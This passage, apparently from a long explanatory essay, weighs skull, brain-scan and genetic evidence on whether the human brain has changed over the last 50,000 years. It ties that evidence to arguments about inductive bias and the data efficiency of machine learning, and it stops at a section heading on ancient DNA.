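# Has the Human Brain Changed over Millennia, and What Does Evolution Imply for the Limits of Machine Learning?

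## What does it mean to say that the brain's hardware is fixed?

Fifty thousand years ago, all humans lived by hunting and gathering, using tools of stone, bone and wood. People now design and program computers. A widespread view is that both groups were born with much the same brain and differ in what they had the chance to learn. Many evolutionary psychologists, who explain behaviour by the conditions in which it evolved, think the brain has changed little in 50,000 years. Others argue that genes with a role in the brain kept changing throughout that time. O'Brien presents both positions for general readers in *Do You Have a Caveman's Brain?* and sides with those who think the brain has changed.

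The dispute matters to research on artificial intelligence (AI) because the human brain is an existing example of a learner that mastered things nobody had designed it for. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, marvelled that people had produced chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains "evolved for hunter gathering". He was answering Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, who holds that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. The Decoder covered the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Other researchers draw nearly the opposite conclusion to Hassabis from the same history. They point out that a newborn inherits the results of a search that ran for hundreds of millions of years, while an untrained machine inherits nothing of the kind. Neither conclusion can be tested until it is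 clear what "hardware" refers to and in what sense it has stayed the same.

### Three ways for a brain to change

"The brain has changed" could mean three different things. The genes of the species may have changed, so that babies now grow different brains. One person's brain may have changed because they learned something. Or the culture may have changed, so that the same kind of baby, with the same ability to learn, now encounters numerals and keyboards instead of flint and animal tracks. *The roots of rationality* similarly distinguishes genetic evolution, cultural evolution and individual learning as processes with different timescales.

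For this debate, "hardware" has to mean the brain design that genes specify for the species, as distinct from the connections one person acquires by living and learning. Only a genetic change is a change of hardware in this sense. The term comes from computing, where installing a new program leaves the chips as they were. The brain has no such separation between program and hardware, because learning alters synapses, the connections through which one nerve cell influences another. Some synapses grow stronger, some weaken, and some form or vanish. Learning French therefore changes the brain physically, and if "hardware" meant the tissue itself, the hardware would change every day.

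*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) stresses that the genome encodes processes that cells carry out as the body develops, not a blueprint of the brain's wiring. The growing brain first makes too many synapses and then prunes the weaker ones. The same genes can therefore produce different brains in different lives, so differences between brain scans of readers and non-readers are not evidence of genetic change. Artificial networks fit the hardware-software analogy better than brains do. A network stores what it has learned in its parameters, adjustable numbers that people often compare loosely with synapses, and an engineer can copy these to another machine without changing the hardware.

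To say that the brain's hardware is fixed is to predict that an infant from 50,000 years ago, raised in a present-day family, would learn to read and program about as well as its classmates. Nobody can run that test, so we have to rely on indirect evidence from skulls and ancient DNA.

The evidence for culture is easier to quantify. People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, and no one gets a million hours of experience. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that people get around these limits through cumulative culture, the knowledge and technique that each generation learns from the last and adds to. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts such as arrowheads, pots and longhouses with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Over a thousand years, a typical dimension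 of an artefact changed by about 42 per cent, and a typical dimension of an animal by about 6 per cent. The width of an arrowhead is a poor measure of skill, and the animals were not people, but the figures show that culture can change a lot while bodies barely change.

### Selection and learning, one inside the other

Natural selection works on populations. Individuals differ in their genes, some differences affect how many of their children survive, and helpful variants become more common in the next generation. What a parent learned does not enter the genes this way.

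How much selection can occur in a given period depends on the number of generations. In *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023) used mutations in present-day genomes to estimate that people had children at an average age of 26.9 years. At that rate, 10,000 years is about 370 generations. The average drifted by a few years over time, so 350 to 400 is a safer estimate.

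Strong selection could have altered brains in the 370 generations since the first farmers, but weak selection would barely have changed the frequency of any single gene variant. Suppose a variant makes up 1 per cent of the copies of its gene in a population, and each copy raises the carrier's number of surviving children by 1 per cent. Leaving chance aside, the ratio of the variant to other variants of the gene grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation. Over 370 generations the ratio grows about 40-fold, and the variant reaches nearly 29 per cent. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, it rises from 1 per cent to only 1.4 per cent.

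Lifetime learning, the change that experience makes to one brain, happens within each generation. It takes seconds to decades, and its results are lost when the person dies unless someone else has learned them. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Jane Wang, 2020) describes evolution and lifetime learning as nested processes. Evolution is the outermost process and supplies starting assumptions that speed up learning within a life. Learning over a lifetime then supplies what a person needs to pick up a new task quickly, such as finding a restaurant in a strange city. For example, animals have an innate tendency to form place cells, which are neurons that tend to fire only when the animal is in one particular spot, but the cells' content for each environment has to be learned.

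Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019) give the same account in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, but draw a conclusion that counts against Hassabis's view. They argue that evolution selects for a learner that exploits the regularities of the environments where brains evolved, rather than a truly general-purpose one.

Evolution and learning also affect each other. If learning a skill early helps survival, selection favours individuals who start life closer to knowing it, and over many generations the skill can become partly inborn. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) points out that it makes learning faster and more reliable, but also less flexible. The effect is not inevitable. In the simulations of *Relocating Nonlinearity* (2026), programs evolved for a hundred generations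 alongside a learning step that started afresh each time and was not inherited. Inborn performance did not catch up with learned performance, and the share that learning contributed often grew, so apparently a skill can remain learned rather than become inborn when learning reliably supplies it.

### What a learner brings to the data

"Bias" sounds like a fault, but no learner can do without it. Suppose a learner sees three points, (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and has to say what height belongs at x = 4. If it knows that the points lie on a straight line, the answer is 8, and two points would have been enough. If it knows nothing of the sort, it has no answer. Every curve of the form

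y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

passes exactly through all three points, whatever number c is, because the added term vanishes at 1, 2 and 3. At x = 4 the height is 8 + 6c. That makes 14 if c is 1, and 2 if c is −1, and some value of c will produce any other number one cares to name.

The assumption of a straight line is an inductive bias. Griffiths gives the standard definition of the term, which is anything other than the data that influences a learner's conclusion. Bayesian statisticians, who treat learning as the revision of prior beliefs, call it a prior, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also links the two terms. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. With exact data, a learner that assumes a straight line needs two points, while one that considers every polynomial up to the fifteenth power of x equally plausible needs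 sixteen.

According to Botvinick and colleagues, strong assumptions reduce the amount of data a learner needs if they match the world, while weak ones let it learn more kinds of pattern, but more slowly. A wrong assumption can keep a model inaccurate no matter how much data it gets, as in *The Technology of Outrage*'s (2024) example of a model that can draw only straight lines when the true relation is y = x².

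A bias need not forbid anything, though. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, takes a fifteenth-order polynomial and adds a penalty that gets steeper with each higher power of x. The model then minimises

misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient on the j-th power. It draws a straight line when a line will do and bends when the data insist. On three problems of differing complexity, this model did as well as or better than both a rigid second-order polynomial and a fifteenth-order one without the penalty, at every amount of data. Inborn biases could be leanings of this sort. A brain that leans towards the patterns of a hunter's world might still learn calculus, given enough calculus to look at.

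### Two arguments from evolution

The moral that Hassabis's remark suggests can now take the form of an argument, the argument from old hardware.

1. The brain design that human genes specify has hardly changed in tens of thousands of years.
2. Human abilities have grown enormously over the same period.
3. Something that hardly changed cannot account for enormous growth.
4. So the growth came from lifetime learning and cumulative culture.
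5. Brains therefore mastered mathematics and programming without a design made for either.
6. A machine, too, can combine a general learning method with good material to learn from.
7. So such a machine can go far, even in tasks for which nobody built it.

Step 1 has to be tested against evidence from skulls and DNA. Even if it is false, Step 4 would still partly hold, because much of the growth is too recent for selection to explain. Electronic computers have existed for about three human generations, which is too short a time for any plausible amount of selection to have produced the ability to program them.

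The inference from people to machines is weaker. A factor that stays constant cannot explain a difference between two eras, but it may be necessary in both. The brain of 50,000 years ago may already have had the biases that mathematics would later exploit, and a machine without them might make no progress with the same lessons. Hassabis replied to LeCun that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. That may well be true, but it leaves open how much data they need, which is the question of sample efficiency.

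The argument from inheritance starts at the other end.

1. Natural selection has searched among brain designs for hundreds of millions of years, and genes carry the results.
2. The results include inductive biases that suit the world people live in.
3. A learner with suitable biases needs less data.
4. An artificial network usually starts from random parameter values and inherits no such results.
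5. So the network needs more data than a person does to reach the same skill.

Zador (2019) states the first two steps strongly in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*: most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning, and highly structured wiring at birth lets animals learn so fast. For step 4, *The Genomic Code* (2024) contrasts the random start of each new machine-learning model with the compressed model that each organism inherits in its genome.

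Some people conclude from step 5 that the machine has a handicap, and others that the comparison is unfair. Hernandez-Garcia (2020), in *Rethinking supervised learning*, asks whether humans can really claim to learn from a few examples if evolution has already provided a "pre-trained model", and suggests that training a network from scratch may resemble a simulation of evolution more than it resembles an adult learning a new concept. Griffiths likewise compares evolution to pretraining, the first and largest phase of a network's training, which uses broad data. If that comparison is right, the handicap need not last, because a network that has learned from data what a baby inherits may also learn new things quickly.

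The size of the genome limits how many biases it can carry, so step 2 could be true but matter little. Step 4 is overstated, since engineers choose a network's layout and learning rule, and both introduce biases. For example, the convolutional network, an early success in image recognition, has a built-in assumption that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture.

The argument from old hardware uses culture to explain the gap between people of two eras, while the argument from inheritance uses genes to explain the gap between a person and a machine. The two are compatible, since genes could supply an excellent learner that has stayed much the same while culture keeps giving it better material. Evidence against one is also not automatically evidence for the other. If brain genes turned out to have changed a good deal since farming began, the argument from old hardware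 would lose its first premise, but the argument from inheritance would be unaffected, because a few hundred generations add little to such a long evolutionary search.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepted part of each view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said evolution may well explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, which mattered to their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He considered it a poor explanation of skill at mathematics and coding, which are recent, and took that skill as a sign that people have better learning machinery in general rather than a complicated prior. But if people start life with a better method of learning, their genes specify it, and by the textbook definition it is an inductive bias like any other. The distinction still matters because a small genome can store a compact general rule more easily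 than a long list of particulars.

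## Has the human brain changed in size or shape?

The argument from old hardware rests on the premise that the inherited design of the brain has hardly changed in tens of thousands of years. Brains rot, so researchers infer their past size and shape from skulls, which can last and which carry the imprint of the growing brain. Some skulls from 300,000 years ago already had room for a brain as large as many people's today. Researchers disagree about what happened afterwards. Some think the brain became rounder within the last 100,000 years, and many think it has lost about a tenth of its volume since the last ice age.

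### How to measure a brain from its skull

Researchers estimate brain size from endocranial volume, the volume of the inside of the skull. The older method is to make a cast of the cavity, called an endocast, and measure how much water it displaces. Most laboratories now scan the skull and calculate the volume by computer. Broken skulls need reconstruction with either method. In *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023) mention a fossil from Ngawi in Java that measured 870 mL by water displacement and 959 mL by scan. However, they suspect that a fossil's condition usually causes more error than the choice of method.

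The result slightly overstates the brain's volume because fluid, membranes and blood vessels take up some of the space, as *From fossils to mind* points out. This doesn't matter as long as researchers compare skulls with skulls. The large variation among healthy people is a bigger problem. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically lie from the average, is around 140 mL, so the average of 23 randomly chosen skulls would be uncertain by about 57 mL either way. Establishing a difference of 22 mL between two periods would require more than 300 skulls from each.

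Fossils are not a random sample either, and an uneven mix of men and women can skew their average brain size. Using brain scans from Framingham, Massachusetts, DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues (2024) found in *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* that men's cranial cavities were on average 155 mL larger than women's. With that difference, a four-fifths male collection of skulls would average nearly 50 mL more than a balanced one from the same population.

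### Three million years of growth

Over millions of years, the change is so large that these problems hardly matter. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils. Brain size stayed roughly level from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, stayed level again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about the end of the last ice age.

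To distinguish growth from random drift, he calculated the rate of change between every pair of dates. If size grows steadily, the rate is the same over short and long intervals. If size only fluctuates around a fixed value, the rate is inversely proportional to the length of the interval, because the differences in size stay about as small however much time passes. Under random drift, the rate falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the interval. All four phases differed significantly from random drift.

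Gingerich also found a slight reduction at the end of the series. But he grouped the fossils in intervals of 100,000 years, about the precision of their dates, so his series cannot show when any change happened within the last few thousand years. His estimated rates do bear on whether a rapid recent change is plausible. He inferred a typical change of about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, over a thousand times the long-term rate, so most of these changes must have cancelled out. A loss of one standard deviation in 3,000 years, or about 110 generations, would take less than 0.01 standard deviations per generation if the changes were all in the same direction.

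Human brains may have grown over this long period without selection steadily favouring cleverer people. In a study published in July 2026, Mark Hubbe and Katerina Harvati compared 87 skulls from the genus *Homo* with six models of evolution. According to the University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026), random change and long standstills explained the differences much better than sustained selection in one direction. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that brains grew mainly when the usual constraints relaxed, perhaps because new techniques brought in more food.

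### A rounder braincase

The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old and have endocranial volumes of around 1,400 mL, within the present-day range. Their faces look modern, but their braincases are long and low, while those of living people are almost globular.

Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz traced the change with endocasts made from scans. The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) reports that brain shape was gradually more modern in younger fossils, independently of size, and that only fossils younger than 35,000 years matched living people. The parietal region and the cerebellum bulged outwards. The parietal region, at the top and back of the brain, contributes to attention, tool use and handling numbers. The cerebellum coordinates movement and also plays a part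 in language and memory. The team concluded that modern brain organisation arose between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Hublin noted that this timing seems to parallel the gradual appearance of modern behaviour in the archaeological record.

That would put part of the change within the 50,000 years in which people say the brain has not changed. The dates are uncertain, though. Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018) reports that the team compared 20 ancient skulls with 89 recent ones. Four of the ancient skulls are 115,000 to 120,000 years old, and the next oldest is about 36,000. The team therefore had no skulls from almost exactly the period in which the shape supposedly became modern, so the change could have come early or late in that gap.

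The globular shape may not have come from a change in the brain. In living people, it develops within a few months around birth, when the brain is growing fast. If evolution had altered that early growth, ancient children's endocasts should differ in shape from those of modern children. In *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, Zollikofer and colleagues (2022) found that fossil and modern children had similarly shaped endocasts. Differences appeared only later, as the face and the base of the skull kept growing, possibly because ancient people chewed or breathed differently. The researchers conclude that the brain has not evolved substantially in 200,000 years.

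This is a serious objection because it tests the brain explanation at the age when that explanation predicts a difference. But fossils of children are scarce, and brains with similar outlines can differ inside. The rounder braincase is well established in adults, but it is weak evidence that the brain's internal structure changed.

### The quarrel over recent shrinkage

Since at least 1934, when von Bonin saw signs of a decrease in Europe over the last 10,000 or 20,000 years, anatomists have reported that human brains are getting smaller. Maciej Henneberg, who provided the largest set of measurements, evaluated nearly 13,000 skulls in 1988, mostly from Europe. He calculated that brain size had fallen by 10 to 17 per cent since the Mesolithic, the last period of hunting and gathering there. By 2004 he had more than 14,000 skulls and estimated a loss of 100 to 150 mL during the Holocene, the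 11,700 years since the last ice age, with most of it in the last 3,000 years. Others found a decrease of 10 per cent in East Asia and Australia, and of 7 per cent among Chinese men since the Bronze Age. Many of these figures are based on the length, breadth and height of the skull, not a direct measurement of its volume.

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, assumed that the brain had shrunk and tried to date the change. They assembled 985 cranial volumes covering ten million years, 699 of them from the Holocene, and ran a change-point analysis, which fits a line that can bend and estimates when it bends. The line turned upwards 2.1 million years ago, became somewhat less steep 1.5 million years ago, and turned sharply downwards about 3,000 years ago (95 per cent confidence interval 1,000 to 5,000 years). The downward slope amounts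 to a loss of about 11 per cent in 3,000 years, roughly fifty times as fast as the earlier growth.

They proposed that writing and the division of labour had reduced what each person needed to know, much as some ants in complex societies have smaller brains. If so, culture would have changed the brain itself, and the argument from old hardware could no longer treat culture and hardware as separate. But the ant evidence shows only that this can happen in ants, and the case for people depends on the date of the change.

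Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, disputed the proposed date of the fall in brain size by criticizing the sample of skulls. More than half of the skulls, 578, were from the last hundred years, while only 23 were from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the fall supposedly began. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where farming and complex societies arose at different times. Of the recent skulls, 165 were from Australian hunter-gatherers, which makes them a poor test of how farming and cities affect brains. Another 307 came from an old collection without details of how the people had lived.

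They then reran the analysis on *Homo sapiens* alone, averaging all skulls from the same century into one value so that recent skulls would not outweigh the rest. They found no significant change point in either the last 300,000 years or the last 30,000. They also pointed out that the original analysis had not tested whether the bend itself was significant, which matters because a search for the best place to bend a line will always find one. When they ran that test on the full original data, the bend at 3,000 years ago was not significant.

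This reanalysis weakens the case for a sudden fall 3,000 years ago, but Villmoare and Grabowski's conclusion that brain size has been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years goes further than their evidence. Only 23 skulls date from the 40 centuries between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, so at least 17 of those centuries have no skulls, and many others can have only one. The analysis gives an average based on one skull the same weight as an average based on 578. With so few skulls, it could easily miss a real loss of 100 mL.

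DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, made much the same objection to the averaging, but conceded that the large number of recent skulls may have shifted their estimated date towards the present. They replaced the old collection, added about 15 skulls from the period with few specimens, and turned to a simpler comparison. The 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from before the Holocene averaged 1,458 mL, while a worldwide sample of 5,288 recent skulls averaged 1,349 mL. A gap of 109 mL between samples of that size would almost never occur by chance.

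The samples may also be biased. John Hawks, an anthropologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Live Science in *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?* that collections of brain sizes contain too many men of European ancestry. If four-fifths of the ancient skulls were male and the recent sample was balanced, that imbalance would account for nearly half of the 109 mL difference.

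In a commentary on *Human brains have shrunk*, De Caro (2024) took up the problem of sex in a group of 25 skulls from Afalou in Algeria, about 11,500 years old. He judged that some 20 were male and left them all out. This gives the following averages.

| Age of the skulls (years) | Number of skulls | Average volume (mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 to 23,400 | 62 | 1,477 |
| 23,400 to 11,700 | 74 | 1,444 |
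| 11,700 to 5,000, with Afalou | 68 | 1,481 |
| 11,700 to 5,000, without Afalou | 43 | 1,446 |
| 5,000 to 100 | 72 | 1,389 |
| About 100 | 10,363 | 1,341 |

De Caro agrees that brain volume fell in the last few thousand years, but thinks it has been falling gradually since the species began. His curve drops by about 50 mL for each tenfold decrease in the skulls' age, so it falls as much between 1,000 and 100 years ago as between 100,000 and 10,000 years ago. The curve therefore shows an accelerating decline rather than a gradual one. It fits the five averages almost perfectly, but age accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation among individual skulls. He also inferred the sex of the Afalou people from their skull volumes, so he excluded those skulls partly because they were large.

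Even so, the table shows that the result depends heavily on one site, Afalou. With Afalou included, the average drops by 92 mL at the 5,000-year line, which is 3.4 times the standard error, the margin expected from sampling alone. Without it, the drop is 57 mL, or 1.9 times the standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The evidence for some decrease since the ice age is fairly good, because researchers have found one in separate collections from several continents, but the evidence for a decrease that began 3,000 years ago is poor.

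Neither side has persuaded the other. Villmoare told Live Science that he sees no evidence of meaningful change since brains acquired their modern form. DeSilva said his group had now looked at more than 5,000 skulls and found a clear worldwide decrease in brain size.

### Do smaller bodies explain smaller brains?

People also became smaller after the ice age. Henneberg puts the average height of men at about 1.75 metres at the end of the ice age and 1.65 metres in farming communities of the middle Holocene. Larger bodies tend to go with larger brains. In *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum in London says smaller bodies very likely explain some of the loss in brain size.

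Smaller bodies probably do not explain most of the decrease in brain size. Hawks calculated in 2011 that the Holocene fall in body weight, about 5 kg, should have reduced brain volume by only 22 mL. The loss that DeSilva and colleagues describe is more than five times as large. They add that bodies began to shrink around 50,000 years ago, long before the date they give for the brain. A better test would use skeletons that preserve both skull and body. PsyPost's *Brains are getting smaller in modern humans* (2021) describes a test of this kind by Jeff Stibel, who used 30 skeletons from the Holocene and 25 from the later part of the ice age. He reported that brains shrank both in absolute size and relative to the body, but with so few skeletons the amount is uncertain.

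Both sides have overstated what the evidence on body size shows. The 2023 reply by DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues argues that smaller bodies would be hard to reconcile with unchanged brains. But if smaller bodies account for a reduction of only 22 mL, no fossil sample now available would show it. Liverpool John Moores University's *Study dismisses hypothesized reduction in modern human brain size*, which presents Grabowski's side, calls it unfounded to infer a shrinking brain from a shrinking skeleton. A smaller skeleton doesn't prove that the brain shrank, but the link between body and brain size still makes a small reduction likely.

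If smaller bodies account for perhaps a fifth of the loss, most of it must have another cause. Stibel points to the warmer climate, in which a smaller brain sheds heat more easily. Others have suggested poorer food, which could keep a child's brain small without any genetic change. Researchers cannot tell from skulls alone whether the cause was genetic or nutritional.

### Larger heads in the twentieth century

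The Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families in one Massachusetts town since 1948, shows how much brain size can change without new genes. DeCarli and colleagues analysed brain scans of 3,226 participants who were born between the 1930s and the 1970s and had no dementia or stroke. After adjustment for age and sex, the volume of the cranial cavity averaged 1,234 mL in people born in the 1930s and 1,321 mL in those born in the 1970s, a rise of 87 mL or about 7 per cent. (The scans left out the space beneath the membrane that covers the cerebellum, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for whole skulls.)

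Greater height explained little of the rise. After also adjusting for height, the averages were 1,238 and 1,315 mL, so 77 mL of the 87 mL increase remained.

Age could have distorted the comparison, since the people born in the 1930s were about 70 when scanned and those born in the 1970s about 46. But the cranial cavity does not shrink with the brain in old age. The researchers also compared 1,145 people aged 55 to 65 when scanned, and those born in the 1950s still had cavities 21 mL larger than those born in the 1940s. The participants were mostly white, healthy and well educated, so the increase may have been larger or smaller in the United States as a whole.

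Forty years is about one and a half generations. Even if brain size depended entirely on genes, selection could have produced such a rise only if the parents in each generation had brains nearly 60 mL larger than their generation's average. There is no evidence that people with large heads had so many more children. DeCarli and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to better health, education and other conditions early in life.

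The Framingham rise is nearly as large as the whole loss claimed for the Holocene. A fall of 100 mL after the ice age could therefore have happened with little or no genetic change, if early farmers fed their children worse than hunters had. Consistent with this, studies of ancient DNA have found no sign of selection on brain volume. The rise also complicates comparisons between ancient and "modern" skulls, because the result depends on whether the modern people were born in 1850 or 1970. Hawks thinks brains in industrialising countries have grown back somewhat over the past 150 years, probably because of better nutrition.

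### What size can show about ability

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, note that across species, larger brains tend to have more neurons, and that artificial networks of a given design perform better with more parameters. They infer that the tripling in brain size since the australopiths, our small-brained ancestors, brought a large gain in cognitive ability. Yet in their model of this growth, the brain expanded as a by-product of selection on fertility.

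Among living people, brain size is only weakly related to intelligence test scores, according to DeSilva, who argues that brains have shrunk and who spoke to Live Science. Albert Einstein's brain corresponds to a skull volume of about 1,291 mL, slightly below the present-day average. If the correlation between brain volume and test scores were 0.25, a brain one standard deviation smaller (about the whole disputed loss) would go with a score a quarter of a standard deviation lower, or less than four IQ points. Applying this estimate to the past also assumes that volume itself causes the difference in scores and that the relation among people alive today holds between eras.

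The fossil record contains similar mismatches. Neanderthals of the last ice age had nearly the same average endocranial volume as *Homo sapiens* of the period (1,459 and 1,458 mL). Tattersall and colleagues add that australopiths made the first stone tools, which no living ape can match, and that australopith brains did not grow larger when the tools were invented or afterward.

Skulls also preserve almost nothing of how a brain was organised inside. An endocast shows the brain's outline and some of its surface folds, but Tattersall and colleagues stress that it does not reveal how densely the neurons were packed or exactly how large each region was. In the Framingham scans, white matter, which connects brain regions, was nearly 8 per cent larger in the youngest group than in the oldest, while the grey matter of the cortex, which contains the nerve cells, showed no reliable trend. The same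 people's skulls would have shown only that their heads were bigger. Two populations with identical skulls could likewise have differed in how quickly their synapses changed with experience, and the argument from old hardware depends far more on that than on brain size.

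## Have the genes that affect the brain kept changing?

Skulls reveal little about the brain's inner workings, so we also need to look at genes. For most of the twentieth century nobody could read ancient DNA, and many biologists assumed that humans had evolved little in recent times. Ernst Mayr, one of the founders of modern evolutionary theory, wrote in 1963 that "man's evolution towards manness suddenly came to a halt". The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould was more definite in 2000: "There's been no biological change in humans in 40,000 or 50,000 years." He added that people had built all of civilisation with the same body and brain. Rogers (2013) lists both statements as conventional wisdom in *Are we still evolving?*

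According to The Free Press, Gould's reason was that people now adapt to new conditions by changing their culture and way of life instead of their genes. A warm coat makes fur unnecessary, but culture can also create selection. Keeping cattle favours adults who can digest milk, and crowded villages favour people who resist the diseases that spread there. Data are needed to tell whether farming and towns also favoured different brains.

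### A speed-up across the genome

The anthropologist John Hawks, who also took part in the dispute over skulls, challenged Gould's view with four colleagues in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007). They had no ancient DNA, so they looked for traces of selection at 3.9 million positions where the DNA of living people varies. A new mutation arises on a single chromosome, among particular neighbouring variants. Chromosomes swap segments in each generation, which gradually separates the mutation from those neighbours. If the mutation spreads quickly, there is little time for swapping, and many people inherit the same long stretch of DNA around it. The length of the stretch gives a rough age of the mutation.

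The team found more than 3,000 such variants in a West African sample, more than 2,800 in a European one and more than 2,300 in an East Asian one. Many had begun to spread around 10,000 years ago, and far fewer 40,000 or 80,000 years ago. That alone doesn't prove a speed-up, because the method detects a variant only while 22 to 78 per cent of chromosomes carry it, and so would miss older variants that had already spread to everyone.

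The team therefore worked out how much humans and chimpanzees would differ if selection had always been this fast. Hawks, in *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, puts the recent rate at about one new favourable change every two years. The two lines have evolved separately for about 6 million years each, or 12 million in total, so at that rate they should differ by 6 million favourable changes. Their proteins actually differ by about 40,000 amino acids, the units that make up proteins, and perhaps a third of those differences are due to selection. Even after allowing for changes outside proteins, Hawks concludes that the recent rate is around 100 times the long-term one.

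His explanation is mainly population growth. More births mean more mutations, and a favourable mutation usually has to arise many times before it spreads. A mutation that gives an advantage of s has only about a 2s chance of spreading, so about nine in ten mutations with a 5 per cent advantage are lost by chance. Farming, towns and new diseases also changed which mutations were favourable.

The figure of 100 is rough and depends on how many of the long shared stretches are due to selection. Even a far smaller speed-up would refute Gould's statement about the body. But it would not show whether the brain has changed, because many of the genes Hawks could identify have to do with infection and diet.

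### Two genes that seemed to explain brain size

Two years earlier, a team led by Bruce Lahn at the University of Chicago had reported recent selection on two genes with an obvious connection to the brain, microcephalin and ASPM. Rare mutations that disable either gene can cause microcephaly, a condition in which the head is at least three standard deviations smaller than expected, usually with intellectual disability. *Microcephalin, a gene regulating brain size, continues to evolve adaptively in humans* (Evans, Gilbert and colleagues, 2005) argued that selection was still spreading a newer version of microcephalin. A companion paper made the same argument for ASPM.

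Science News' *Evolving genes may not size up brain* reports that the team dated the newer microcephalin variant to about 37,000 years ago and the ASPM variant to about 5,800 years ago. HHMI, a medical research institute that supported Lahn, noted in an announcement that these dates roughly matched the origin of culture and the arrival of farming and writing. The match made it tempting to conclude that better brain genes had spread and led to civilisation.

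If the story is right, carriers of the newer versions should have larger brains or do better on tests. Researchers can check this in living people because both the older and newer versions are still common. *Genes, Cognition, and Communication* (Bishop, 2009) reviews three attempts to find such a difference. Roger Woods and colleagues measured the brains of 120 people with magnetic resonance imaging and found no effect of either gene on volume. Another group tested 644 Canadian adults and found no link to general mental ability, social intelligence or head circumference.

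The largest attempt came from Lahn's own team, working with psychologists. Mekel-Bobrov, Posthuma and colleagues (2007), in *The ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin*, looked for a link to intelligence in 2,393 people and found none. With 60 people in each group and a standard deviation of 140 mL, the brain scans could easily have missed a moderate effect, meaning a difference of less than about 50 mL. The intelligence study was much more sensitive, and should have detected a difference of more than about 1.2 IQ points if its two groups were of similar size.

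The evidence for selection on ASPM was also weak. Lahn's team had compared the gene's variation with computer simulations of human history and found it unusual. *Comment on "Ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM"* (Yu, Hill and colleagues, 2007) compared it with many other places in the genome and found it ordinary. This is the better comparison, because the other places went through the same migrations and population booms as ASPM, whereas a simulation includes only the history its programmers thought of. One of the critics was David Reich, whose laboratory at Harvard later carried out the largest study of selection in ancient DNA.

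Bishop calls the episode a cautionary tale. A mutation that disables a gene may reveal what the gene is necessary for, but not what its common variants do. Cutting a car's fuel line stops the car, but that doesn't mean cars with slightly wider fuel lines go faster. Both genes are also active outside the brain, so any selection on them may have had nothing to do with thinking.

Common variants that do affect mental abilities tend to have very small effects. Bishop gives the example of a variant in KIAA0319, a gene with a replicated link to dyslexia. The variant makes up 70 per cent of copies of the gene in people with dyslexia and 62 per cent in people without. If one in ten people has dyslexia, the risk is about 11 per cent with the variant and 8 per cent without it. Twin studies nevertheless show that reading ability is fairly heritable, so many such variants must be involved. A search for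 recent brain evolution that looks at one promising gene at a time is likely to miss nearly all of it.

### Differences from Neanderthals

Researchers also look for important changes by comparing the genes of living people with those of Neanderthals, whose ancestors separated from ours perhaps 600,000 years ago. Any genetic difference from Neanderthals that nearly all living people share could be part of what makes a modern brain.

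Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other vertebrates but changed quickly in the human line, and some of them influence the developing brain. *Analysis of Human Accelerated DNA Regions Using Archaic Hominin Genomes* compared these changes with DNA from Neanderthals and from Denisovans, a related extinct group. Only 8 per cent of the changes were missing from both. Most of the rapid change therefore began before our line split from theirs, long before the 50,000 years at issue here. Some of it may not reflect selection, since biases in DNA repair can also make a region change fast.

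The best-known candidate among the later changes is TKTL1, a gene whose protein differs by one amino acid between Neanderthals and almost everyone alive today. Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported in 2022 that the modern version made the brains of mouse and ferret embryos produce more of a type of cell that gives rise to neurons. Roberto Herai, Alysson Muotri and colleagues objected the following year that some living people carry the supposedly Neanderthal version. If they are right, the modern version cannot be essential to a modern human brain, though it could still affect how many neurons grow. Either way, the change is too old to distinguish people today from those of 50,000 years ago, who were already *Homo sapiens*.

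### A test on nearly 16,000 ancient people

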